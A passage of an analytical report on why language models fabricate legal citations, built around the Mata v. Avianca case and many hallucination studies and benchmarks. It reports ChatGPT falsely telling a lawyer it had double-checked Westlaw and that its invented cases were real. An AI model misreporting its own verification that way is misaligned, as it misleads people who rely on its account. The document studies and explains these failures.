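Suppose a user asks for the first page of an obscure decision involving Delta. The airline's name appears many times in the model's training data, and the page number perhaps once or never. If Delta's name has the same effect as Karpathy's, recognizing it suppresses the refusal and the model gives a page number. Recognizing a well-known judge's name could likewise suppress the refusal and lead the model to put him on a panel he never joined. This would account for some of the misattributions in *Mata*.

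The order of events in *Mata* doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Schwartz's first prompts named no case, and ChatGPT came up with "Varghese" itself. It could, however, have recognized the subject matter (the Montreal Convention, bankruptcy, limitation periods). Lindsey and colleagues think that familiar topics suppress refusals the way familiar names do, but the hallucination experiments they describe all use people's names.

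Gemma's behavior on song titles is also evidence against this. The "unknown" pattern was active on "Turquoise Submarine", even though every word in it is ordinary and the title closely resembles a famous one. If case names work the same way, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" should register as unfamiliar even though the airline is real. Researchers could test this by giving an open model real and invented cases against the same airlines and measuring both patterns.

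### Asking whether the case is real

Schwartz asked ChatGPT to confirm its work. Smartphone screenshots included with his affidavit of May 25, 2023 show that he typed "Is varghese a real case", and ChatGPT answered that it was. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologized for the confusion and said it had double-checked, and that the case existed and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It also said the other cases were real.

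The screenshots are undated. If Schwartz asked before filing the brief on March 1, he was making a naive attempt to check it. If he asked after Avianca's reply of March 15, he already had reason to think that the cases didn't exist. Either way, ChatGPT had no access to Westlaw, so it couldn't have double-checked anything.

An internal signal that the case was unfamiliar might not have helped, because such signals seem to have little influence on how models answer direct questions. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma yes-or-no questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" The model favored yes even for names about which it had got every fact wrong. Adding the "known" direction made it slightly more likely to say yes, and adding the "unknown" direction made it slightly less likely to say yes to names it knew.

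The earlier answer is also still in the conversation. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to overrate the plausibility of their own answers, and note that a model normally can't distinguish text it wrote from text someone else supplied. By the time Schwartz asked, the conversation probably contained the name and citation of "Varghese" several times, as a conversation about a real case would.

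In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of an earlier mistake. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether any U.S. senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT answered 40% correctly on average and GPT-4 only 17%. GPT-4 denied, for example, that 9677 is prime and justified this by claiming that it equals 13 × 745.

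They then started a new session and asked the same model about each false claim alone, such as whether 13 divides 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They call this pattern snowballing. Both models gave yes or no as the first token more than 95% of the time, before any working, and then wrote a justification to match. Asking for step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the errors, but in about 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, it had made a claim that it would reject if asked about it separately.

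The 67% and 87% may slightly overstate the models' ability to recognize false claims. Every claim tested was false, so a model that tended to answer no would also have scored well. The questions also differ from Schwartz's, because a model can work out whether 13 divides 9677 but not whether a decision starts on page 1339. A new session would remove the pressure to be consistent with earlier answers, but it wouldn't supply the missing fact. When Willison asked about "Varghese" in May 2023, he still got a fake on some tries.

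*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing without assuming that models can tell what they know. According to the paper, repeating a wrong answer in the prompt strengthens a learned association between sequences of words, much as mentioning *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. The new-session results are also consistent with this explanation, because a new session removes the words that strengthened the association. Those results show that the model can produce the right answer under other conditions, but it may not have had that answer available while writing the wrong one.

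### How doubt fades in a long answer

Fake opinions are much longer than the answers in these experiments. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a preprint from July, follows errors through long responses by three families of open models. At each position he compares the model's probability for a candidate token, $p_M$, with that of a stronger model, $p_O$:

$$\delta(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_O(x)$$

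The average of $\delta^2$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

The variance, which he calls risk, measures how unevenly the two models disagree across the candidate tokens. Computing it requires the stronger model, so it isn't directly available to the weaker one. The weaker model does have its own entropy, which is high when it spreads its probability over many tokens.

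At the first unsupported claim in a response, both entropy and risk jump. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the entropy halves within one token, while the risk takes three to five tokens to halve. The model is soon confident again, even though it is building on a claim that the stronger model rated as doubtful. The invented "Zicherman" reads as though this had happened. After the claim that Korean Air filed for bankruptcy, a stay and then an order lifting it are easy to predict, so the model would show no sign of uncertainty when writing those later sentences.

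Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, an unsupported claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size. Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, a detection method that samples several answers and checks whether they mean the same thing. It scored follow-on errors about 30% lower than first errors, although follow-on errors were nearly four times as common. A check based only on the model's own probabilities may therefore catch the first invented detail and miss most of the rest.

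Reducing the risk while a model was writing cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74% in six models. This is causal evidence, but the method required running the stronger model alongside, so it doesn't show that the weaker model could have caught its own mistakes.

The preprint's headline claim that bigger models are less reliable is misleading. On one set of questions, the largest Qwen3 model deteriorates more over a response than the smallest but remains far more accurate throughout. The largest starts with 11% of its claims false and the smallest with 63%. These rates rise by 153% and 14% respectively, which works out to about 28% and 72% false at the end.

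### When the right authority is missing

Demir's October study *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests whether a model declines to answer when none of the available authorities is right, which is the outcome that matters to a lawyer. It uses CaseHOLD, a set of passages from U.S. court opinions. Each passage cites a case, with the court's short description of the holding removed, and the model has to pick that description from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, that none of them is right, and made it the correct answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

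He tested six chat models and four decision models. A decision model is built on a language model but returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The first, TypeSafe's Jev, came out in September 2026.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
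| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Chat | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Chat | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Chat | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Chat | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Chat | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Chat | 85.6% | 2.1% |

In one example, the passage cites *In re Bernal* on what remedy a court should give. All six chat models chose a holding from an unrelated case, while three of the four decision models chose "none".

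The probability pplx-decider gave to "none" separated questions with and without a correct holding better than any other decision model's, with an AUROC of 0.887. Yet it picked a wrong holding more than half the time. The model had information about when no holding was correct, but its ordinary answers made poor use of it. Jev had a weaker signal, with an AUROC of 0.784, but picked far fewer wrong holdings because it declined much more readily. So a good part of the difference between models comes from how strong a signal they need before they decline, and rewards for guessing could plausibly affect that.

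A chat model's stated confidence has a similar problem. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding on 60% of the questions where none was right, and its stated confidence in those picks averaged 91%. Treating picks with stated confidence below 90% as refusals removed many of the wrong ones. But a user would need questions with known answers to find that threshold.

A second model can serve as a check. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding on 18.4% of a test sample that mixed both kinds of question. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, this fell to 9.4%. But the share of questions sent to a person for review even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

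Most of these models are small and cheap, and Demir ran the chat models at their lowest reasoning setting where they had one, so stronger models may do better. The test also uses real cases with the wrong holding attached, which resemble misrepresented cases more than fabricated citations. And it measures only the models' answers, so it can't show that a misfiring internal recognition signal caused the wrong picks.

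### How strong the causal evidence is

Experiments that change the signal are the best evidence that it causes refusals. But Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as large as the activation vector itself, which may push a model into states that never occur in normal use. For example, when asked about Leo Barnhorst, a player the smaller Gemma model has no information about, the unmodified model gave Berlin as his birthplace. With a moderate push along the "unknown" direction, it declined to answer, but with a stronger push it called him a professional soccer player.

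Removing the direction from the weights is more convincing because it adds nothing to the model, and it reduced refusals in both Gemma and Llama. But the effects were weaker in the larger models, and adding the "known" direction didn't reduce refusals in Llama.

These signals probably cause some refusals. There is much less evidence that false recognition causes hallucinations in ordinary use. The main natural example is the question about Karpathy, in one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how common it is.

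Not every hallucination comes from false recognition. Ferrando and colleagues looked at questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered instead of declining, and found another pattern whose activity before the answer predicted mistakes with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same pattern is active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown facts. In these cases, the model had some indication that it might be wrong before it answered.

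The same signals worked for players, films, cities and songs, and similar ones turned up in models from three companies. But the researchers chose the signals because they worked across those four types, so the result is little evidence that they would work for judges, docket numbers or case names.

### Where the predictions differ

The three explanations mostly agree that a chatbot will probably be wrong if it answers a question about an obscure case with unfamiliar parties. They differ when the case is just as obscure but the parties are famous. Suppose researchers take decisions that appear equally often in a known training set, half involving Delta and half involving little-known small companies, and ask a chatbot for the page number on which each begins. If rarity alone matters, errors and refusals should be about equally common in both halves. If recognizing a party overrides a default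 refusal, the chatbot should decline less often and invent more page numbers for the Delta cases. The view that chatbots merely continue text makes no clear prediction.

Another test is to tell chatbots that errors will be penalized. If they guess mainly because guessing is rewarded, they should then decline whenever they are unsure. In the experiments by Kalai and colleagues, chatbots still declined far too rarely. A misfiring check could explain this, because a penalty doesn't help if the model's confidence is too high. If that is the cause, the remaining errors should cluster on questions with familiar names, but the published averages don't show whether they do.

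Demir's material would allow a similar test with real opinions. He replaced the case names and citations in 406 passages with fictitious ones, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. Models therefore don't need to recognize a case to find its holding. But in that test, the correct holding was always among the options. If familiar names make models less likely to refuse, fictitious names should make them choose "none" more often when the holding is missing.

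## Whether newer models and database searches have ended the errors

Newer models and database searches have reduced the errors but haven't ended them. Schwartz used an early version of ChatGPT that couldn't search a database of cases. OpenAI has since replaced its models many times, and legal publishers now sell research tools that look up real decisions before they answer.

### Questions about random federal cases

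Dahl and colleagues made the first systematic measurements, on models from 2023. They drew 5,000 decisions from each level of the federal courts and questioned four models about them: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The models could not look anything up. For most questions, the researchers compared the answers with existing records of each case. GPT-4 did best, with 58% of its answers false, and Llama 2 did worst, with 88%.

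The averages hide large differences between questions. The table shows error rates for three of them when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Question | Level | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | Supreme Court | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| | Courts of appeals | 49% | 64% | 70% | 68% |
| | District courts | 83% | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| What is its citation? | Supreme Court | 69% | 64% | 83% | 95% |
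| | Courts of appeals | 47% | 92% | 99.9% | 100% |
| | District courts | 27% | 94% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | Supreme Court | 80% | 83% | 86% | 88% |
| | Courts of appeals | 96% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| | District courts | 92% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

The zeros in the first row mean little because the prompt included each case's citation, and only Supreme Court decisions appear in the *U.S. Reports*. A citation to the Federal Reporter leaves 13 possible courts, and one to the Federal Supplement leaves 94. Random guesses would be wrong 92% of the time for the first group and 99% for the second. GPT-4 was wrong less often than that, so its answers reflected some information about where cases were decided.

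The models were much less accurate about judges. GPT-4 named the wrong author of an opinion 80% of the time, while picking at random from the nine sitting justices would give the wrong name about 89% of the time. Llama 2 credited far too many opinions to Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* decision. PaLM 2 credited too many to John McLean, who is better known for his dissents, including the one in *Dred Scott*.

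GPT-4's error rate on citations falls from 69% for the Supreme Court to 27% for district courts. The drop is more likely to reflect refusals, which Dahl and colleagues count as non-hallucinations, than better knowledge of obscure trial court decisions. They report that refusals were generally rare, but GPT-4 may well have declined more often on this question. When they asked it for any quotation from an appeals court opinion, its error rate was 0.1% without worked examples and 64% with them, which also looks like a difference in willingness to answer.

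On some harder questions the models did no better than chance. GPT-4 was wrong half the time about whether an appeals court had affirmed or reversed a lower court's decision. There is no simple record of a case's central holding to check answers against, so the researchers asked for the holding twice and counted contradictions, which catches only some errors. GPT-4 contradicted itself on 60% of Supreme Court cases and 83% of appeals court cases.

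The models scored best when asked whether a case was real. They did well partly because all the test cases were real and the models tended to answer yes about any case, including invented ones. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT the same question about "Varghese".

Every model except Llama 2 had a much lower error rate on the most prominent Supreme Court cases, roughly the top tenth when ranked by how central each case is in the network of citations. Errors were most common on the oldest and newest cases and least common on those from 1953 to 1969. Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the Ninth, Second, Third and First Circuits and worst on the D.C. Circuit. These results mostly fit the idea that rarely mentioned facts are harder to learn. The D.C. Circuit is an exception, because lawyers generally consider it the most influential appeals court.

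Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with false premises. Some asked about a judge's dissent in a case where that judge hadn't dissented. GPT-4 answered as if the dissent existed for 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases, roughly twice as often as GPT-3.5. Others asked for the year in which a case was overruled, when no court had overruled it. GPT-4 supplied a year 53% of the time, GPT-3.5 82% and PaLM 2 every time. Llama 2's answers almost never accepted a false premise, but often only because they wrongly stated that the case or justice didn't exist.

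Lawyers can't infer much from these figures about how many false citations to expect in a draft. The researchers sampled evenly across years, so their Supreme Court cases include many from the nineteenth century that few people would ask about. And a model writing a brief can stick to famous cases.

### Eight versions of ChatGPT

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) directly measured false citations in drafts. They worked backward from court filings that contained AI-generated fakes to prompts that could have produced them. One prompt lists the reasons a plaintiff can't pay the filing fee and asks for a formal objection, with citations to relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation.

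Researchers gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced over 8,000 citations, or about 11 per document. The researchers checked every citation in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name didn't match the case at that volume and page.

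About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The lowest rate was 1.23%, from GPT-4o models released in mid-2024. The rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025.

Suppose a brief contains 20 citations, each with the same chance $r$ of being false, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is false is

$$1-(1-r)^{20}$$

| Model | False citations | Expected number in 20 | Chance of at least one in 20 |
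|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 5 | 99.7% |
| Best GPT-4o | 1.23% | 0.25 | 22% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 1.3 | 74% |

A brief with four citations from GPT-5.1 would be about as likely to contain a false one as a brief with 20 from the best GPT-4o. In practice, false citations probably cluster in certain briefs, which would lower the chance that any given brief has one.

The increase since mid-2024 contradicts the common expectation that newer models make fewer errors. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article on LLRX, a website for law librarians and researchers, compares Dahl and colleagues' hallucination rates for Llama 2 (88%), GPT-3.5 (69%) and GPT-4 (58%). It describes improvement with each generation as fairly consistent. But Llama 2 is newer than GPT-3.5 and comes from a different company, so the comparison is partly between companies rather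 than generations.

It isn't clear why the rate went up. Newer models write more citations per document and cite less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited by other courts more than 500 times, compared with 105 for one of the GPT-4o models. But that doesn't explain GPT-5.1's result, because the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and still had the lowest error rate.

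Training models to reason may also make them less likely to decline to answer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that such training worsened abstention by 24% on average. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether this happened with GPT-5.1.

The comparison was also chosen partly in hindsight, since it sets a recent model against the best of the earlier ones, and some of the gap could be luck. But the increase is probably real, because the reported p-value of 0.001 would remain below 0.05 even after correcting for all 28 possible pairs of models.

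The study's prompts come from filings in which a chatbot had already gone wrong, so they may be unusually likely to produce fakes. Like Schwartz's, they also request supporting cases without allowing for the possibility that there are none. But the 6.57% figure leaves out misrepresented cases, so the share of seriously flawed citations must be higher. All eight models are from one company, and the rate could differ for chatbots that search the web.

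The prompts are also tidier than many real ones. Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks measure an upper bound on performance, because a legal expert has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in order. People without lawyers tend to bury important facts in a long story or leave them out. Lou and Shin cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which models filled in missing information without saying so 41.1% of the time. Liu and colleagues' prompts contain numbered lists of reasons, so they would hide most of this problem.

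### The strongest models of late 2026

GPT-5.1 is almost a year old, but it was a strong model when it came out. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, then ranked it second on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. The main score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* with scores of 44 and 43. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined 9%. GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the three most accurate entries, the third of which got 65% right, so by the same formula it answered at most about 21% wrongly.

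When Fable 5.1 didn't know an answer, it usually gave one anyway. Artificial Analysis defines a model's hallucination rate as its wrong answers divided by the sum of its wrong answers and refusals, which works out to roughly 73% for Fable 5.1. The lowest rate, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declines almost every question it doesn't answer correctly.

The 24% can't be compared directly with GPT-5.1's 6.57%, because the benchmark's questions are set for the model, whereas a model drafting a brief chooses its own cases. Still, the 24% makes it unlikely that the strongest models have stopped inventing facts when they answer from memory.

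How often models make errors in legal work depends heavily on the material. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) covers essay answers by several models, including OpenAI's o3. An annotator checked every mention of a statute or court decision and found errors in 14.8% of the mentions of statutes and 66.9% of the mentions of court decisions. Giving the models the text of the relevant law, which is the basic idea behind retrieval, consistently reduced the errors.

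### How retrieval works and where it fails

A legal research tool with retrieval answers a question in roughly four steps.

1. Before anyone asks a question, the developer divides the database of opinions into passages and indexes them.
2. When a question arrives, the software scores the passages for relevance. A keyword method such as BM25 favors passages that share rare words with the question. A method such as E5 uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are close to those of the question, which can find a match even if the wording is different.
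3. The software puts the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, along with the question.
4. The language model writes an answer from this longer prompt, usually with links to the sources.

The third step should prevent most fabricated citations, since the prompt now contains each case's name, volume and page for the model to copy. But several things can still go wrong.

A search can find the wrong document. Schwartz wanted cases in which an airline's bankruptcy stay had paused a deadline. A keyword search could easily rank *Kaiser Steel* highly because it involves a stay, though not one caused by a bankruptcy. The best result would have been *Ireland*, in which the court rejected the argument Schwartz wanted to make.

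The search can also find a relevant decision from the wrong court, or one that is no longer good law. Even a real Eleventh Circuit decision in Mata's favor wouldn't have bound Castel, whose court is in the Second Circuit. Similar wording doesn't show which sources still apply, and Dahl and colleagues point out that a retrieval system needs some way to determine this when courts disagree or a decision has been overruled.

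A model can misstate a court's holding even when the right opinion is in its prompt. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) describes how this can happen with the AI tools of Westlaw and LexisNexis. Asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense, such a tool might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case as allowing the defense under certain conditions, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says."

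Finally, the database may contain nothing that answers the question, but a system that always passes on the highest-scoring passages will still give the model something. The model then has real cases on a related subject and a user who expects an answer. Lou and Shin cite work by Joren and colleagues showing that leading models often hallucinate in this situation instead of declining to answer, and become more confident as they receive more material that is still insufficient.

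These chances of failure compound, as they do for the parts of a citation. A tool has to find the right opinion, check that it still applies and describe it correctly. If it is 90% reliable at each step and the errors are independent, it would get all three right only 73% of the time.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invented cases are only the simplest failure, and that a legal claim is reliable only if the cited authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at that stage of the case. This standard fits lawyers' needs better than checking that a citation exists, but it takes much more work to apply because someone has to read the opinion.

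### Tests of legal research tools

Vendors made strong claims for these products before anyone had tested them independently. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a preprint by researchers at Stanford and Yale, quotes Casetext on "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters on avoiding them and LexisNexis on "hallucination-free" legal citations.

In the peer-reviewed version of *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report tests of three commercial tools and GPT-4. They wrote over 200 legal questions, registered them in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement.

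| Tool | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | over 17% |
| AI-Assisted Research (Westlaw) | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 43% |

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the researchers' own summary, gives a slightly higher hallucination rate for Westlaw's tool, over 34%. The tool answered 42% of the questions accurately, so about a quarter of its answers were neither accurate nor hallucinated.

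The researchers and LexisNexis could both be right about its product, because they use "hallucination" differently. LexisNexis counts a link to a real case as free of hallucination, even if the sentence before it misstates the holding. Magesh and colleagues count the misstatement as an error, and so would a judge. Their 17% also can't be compared with GPT-5.1's 6.57%, because their figure is per answer and includes misrepresented cases, while Liu and colleagues' figure is per citation and excludes them.

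The results fit the idea that retrieval helps a model find some facts but doesn't check what it writes about them. A stricter test would run the same model with and without search, and count fabricated citations and misrepresented cases separately. The comparison with GPT-4 isn't such a test, because the commercial tools may differ from GPT-4 in more than search.

The products have also changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions. Its percentages may not apply to current ones, but the errors haven't disappeared. According to Demir, a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

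A more recent experiment shows how much the error rate depends on the search method. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) by combining the search methods BM25 and E5 with four language models. They used 149 questions on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 on Luxembourg's civil code, in French. They checked each claim in an answer against the reference material. The table shows the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support.

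| Model | GDPR, BM25 | GDPR, E5 | Civil code, BM25 | Civil code, E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |

On both sets of questions, GPT-5 did best with BM25 but was worse than GPT-4 with E5. So a newer model doesn't necessarily improve a retrieval system, and neither search method is better for every model. On the GDPR questions, most of GPT-5's additional errors with E5 were claims that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted. The evidence contradicted at least one claim in 5.3% of GPT-5's answers, compared with 11.4% of GPT-4's.

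The exact percentages deserve some caution. On the civil code, GPT-5 with BM25 had an 8.3% error rate on the broad measure but 16.6% on the strict one, which counts only contradicted claims. A strict count can't exceed a broad one if both rely on the same judgments, so some claims were presumably judged differently for the two measures. The questions also concern legislation, so the results are little evidence of how well models identify which court decided a case or whether the case is still good law.

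Das and colleagues' counts for the GDPR questions also show errors bunching together. GPT-5 with BM25 made 51 false or unsupported claims in 149 answers. If these had fallen at random, about 29% of the answers would have contained at least one, but only 20% did. If false citations in briefs bunch together in the same way, the 74% chance of at least one in a 20-citation brief from GPT-5.1 is somewhat too high.

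False premises remain a problem even with retrieval. Das and colleagues repeated the test on 142 questions written by legal experts, and error rates were high on those with a false premise. In the original set, questions typical of legal experts generally led to fewer errors than those typical of civil officers or ordinary citizens. Lou and Shin would expect this, though the original set had only 13 questions with false premises.

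### Programs that check citations

Liu and colleagues tested whether models can catch false citations, even if they can't avoid making them, using 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed before 2022, when AI-generated errors were unlikely, and inserted false details into half of them. The other 300 texts were models' descriptions of holdings from Dahl and colleagues' study, which Liu's team checked again by hand.

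The checking program lets a language model search CourtListener and the web, open an opinion and search within it. After each action, the model updates a written record that marks citations, quotations and holdings as correct, false or still undecided. It has up to 30 steps per excerpt. The researchers also tested Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a model carry out tasks with tools.

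A checker's recall is the share of the errors that it finds, and its precision is the share of its warnings that are justified.

| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

For every 100 errors, GPT-5 with tools would find about 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find about 63 and raise about 20. A law clerk with little time might prefer Claude Code, but someone about to sign a brief would probably accept the extra false alarms to miss fewer errors.

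Precision would be lower on ordinary briefs, because they contain fewer errors than the test, in which about 25% of citations have something wrong with them. If only 6.57% did, and the checkers raised false alarms on correct citations at the same rate, GPT-5's precision would fall to roughly 13% and Claude Code's to about 41%. These estimates are rough, since a checker can raise several warnings about one citation.

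The checkers' success also varied greatly by type of error. The table gives recall for the two main systems and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model that used the same tools as GPT-5.

| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such case | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Name and citation belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page within the right case | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
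| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented case | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

The perfect scores in the first row come from an easy test. The researchers made up citations to reporters that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", while ChatGPT's fakes in *Mata* had real reporters and plausible numbers. The test in the second row is closer to the *Mata* fakes, because both the name and the citation belong to real cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all of these too, so either would very likely have caught "Varghese".

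Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch, largely because many free copies of opinions don't show where the official pages begin and end. About a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

Gaps in the database also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find, many of them in formats used only by Westlaw or Lexis. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, apparently treating absence from the database as proof that a citation was fake. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. It confirmed another 40 through other sources, for example by finding an opinion that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided. Undecided results are useful because a person then knows where to look.

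The checkers also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made before chatbots existed. One brief misspelled *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer v. Doe", and another cited volume 587 of the *U.S. Reports* instead of 567. The decisions cited were real, unlike the cases in *Mata*, and a reader could still find them with a little effort.

Full briefs would be harder to check than these excerpts. GPT-5 took 15.3 steps on average for a text with three or four citations and ran out of steps on 29.5% of the test excerpts. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would take around 90 steps. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations and would take more than 4,000 steps.

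## Why a false answer looks right to a reader without expertise

People often judge a chatbot's answer by how it reads, rather than looking up every citation as a checking program does. A false legal answer usually reads much like a true one.

### What the cues used to show

Readers who don't know the law can't check an answer against it, so they judge the answer by what they can see. It may be fluent and confident, with exact names, dates and numbers, correctly formatted citations, and a few familiar companies or judges.

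These cues used to be fairly good evidence because they took work to produce. Someone who could write a page in the style of an appeals court had usually studied law, and someone who cited a volume and page number had usually copied them from somewhere. Careless writers tended to omit or garble details, but few would have made up a panel of judges. A forger could fake all of these cues, but forging an opinion took longer than finding a real one and could end a lawyer's career.

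The strength of a cue depends on how much more often it comes with real cases than with fake ones. If $d$ is a detail such as a full citation, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid d)}{P(\text{fake}\mid d)} = \frac{P(d\mid \text{real})}{P(d\mid \text{fake})}\times\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{fake})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a case is real, and that 90% of real cases but only 1% of fakes come with a full citation. A full citation is then 90 times as likely for a real case as for a fake, so seeing one should raise the odds to 810 to 1. But if a chatbot gives full citations for 90% of its fakes too, a full citation is equally likely either way and the odds stay at 9 to 1. A reader who still assumes that fakes rarely have full citations will feel almost certain about a case that has a one in ten chance of being fake.

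Chatbots supply the names and numbers that make an answer look credible, even when a case doesn't exist, because legal text nearly always contains them. Familiar names can also survive a quick check, since a reader who looks up KLM will find that the airline exists. A long, detailed answer tends to get more trust than a short one, though it arguably deserves less because each added name or number could be wrong.

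### The lawyers' accounts

Schwartz had litigated for about 30 years, but he was close to being a lay reader on the question he was researching. He told the court that he had always practiced in state court, and his side's brief on sanctions described the question as a federal bankruptcy issue "with which he was completely unfamiliar".

At the hearing on June 8, 2023, he testified that he had thought ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". He had heard about it from press reports and family. His trust would have made some sense if he had been right, because a search result does show that a page exists.

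In a declaration two days earlier, which Castel quoted, Schwartz listed what had made the cases look reliable: captions (the headings that name the parties), detailed facts, legal analysis that "sounded authentic", and "the names of the judges from the correct locations". But Higginbotham was from the wrong location, so Schwartz can't have checked every judge against the court. *Lawyer Suing Avianca Used ChatGPT Which Invented 6 Cases*, Lee's live account of the hearing, paraphrases Schwartz as saying that he looked up "the judge". If he meant Jordan, the supposed author of "Varghese", he would have found a real judge on the right court.

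Schwartz also testified that he had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases on Fastcase, which may have reassured him about the others. A human researcher who gets two citations right has probably looked up the rest, but a chatbot can reproduce two real citations from its training data and invent the next.

He couldn't find "Varghese", and explained: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." This was partly reasonable, because a failed search on his firm's limited Fastcase account was weak evidence that a case was fake. But he knew of free websites where he could look up a reported decision by its citation, and a case with a Federal Reporter citation is published by definition.

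According to Lee, Castel put this point to Schwartz at the hearing. Schwartz said he had thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department". Castel did not find this credible from a litigator of 30 years, and Schwartz agreed shortly afterwards that F.3d was the third edition of the Federal Reporter. His first answer might sound plausible from a New York state lawyer, because the state's main intermediate appeals court has four departments.

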